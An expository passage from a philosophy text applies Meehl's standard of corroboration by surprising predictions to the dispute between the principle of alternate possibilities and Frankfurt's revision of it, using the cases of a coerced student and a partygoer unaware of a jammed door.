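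A theory earns the right to be defended by successfully predicting things that would be a very strange coincidence if it were false. Meehl called this Salmon's principle, after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Newton's theory had many such successes by the time Uranus strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers were right to look for another planet before giving up the theory. In a passage quoted in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, Meehl still rejects ad hoc changes, but says that a theory's successes justify defending it by other means. He offered all this as rough guidance, not a strict rule.

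A successful prediction gives a theory little support if rival theories predicted the same thing. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that the back of the brain contains a lot of information about what a person sees, but Ferrante and colleagues point out that many other theories predict this too. In philosophy, the equivalent of a surprising prediction is a principle implying the correct verdict on a case that nobody had in mind when they proposed it, where rival principles imply a different verdict.

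By this standard, the principle of alternate possibilities has less past success to support it than it may seem to. It explains why we excuse Kurt, whom a bully forces to steal a classmate's lunch, but so does Frankfurt's replacement, which excuses people who acted only because they could not have done otherwise. The two principles give different answers about the guest who happily stays at a party without knowing that the door has jammed. The original implies that he is not responsible for staying, while Frankfurt's allows that he is. If most people who had never heard of this dispute agreed with the original principle about the guest and a range of similar cases, the judge would have some reason to be patient with its defenders over Jones. If most people sided with Frankfurt, an amendment made to escape Jones would have no past success to draw on, and the judge should treat the amended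 principle as a new claim.
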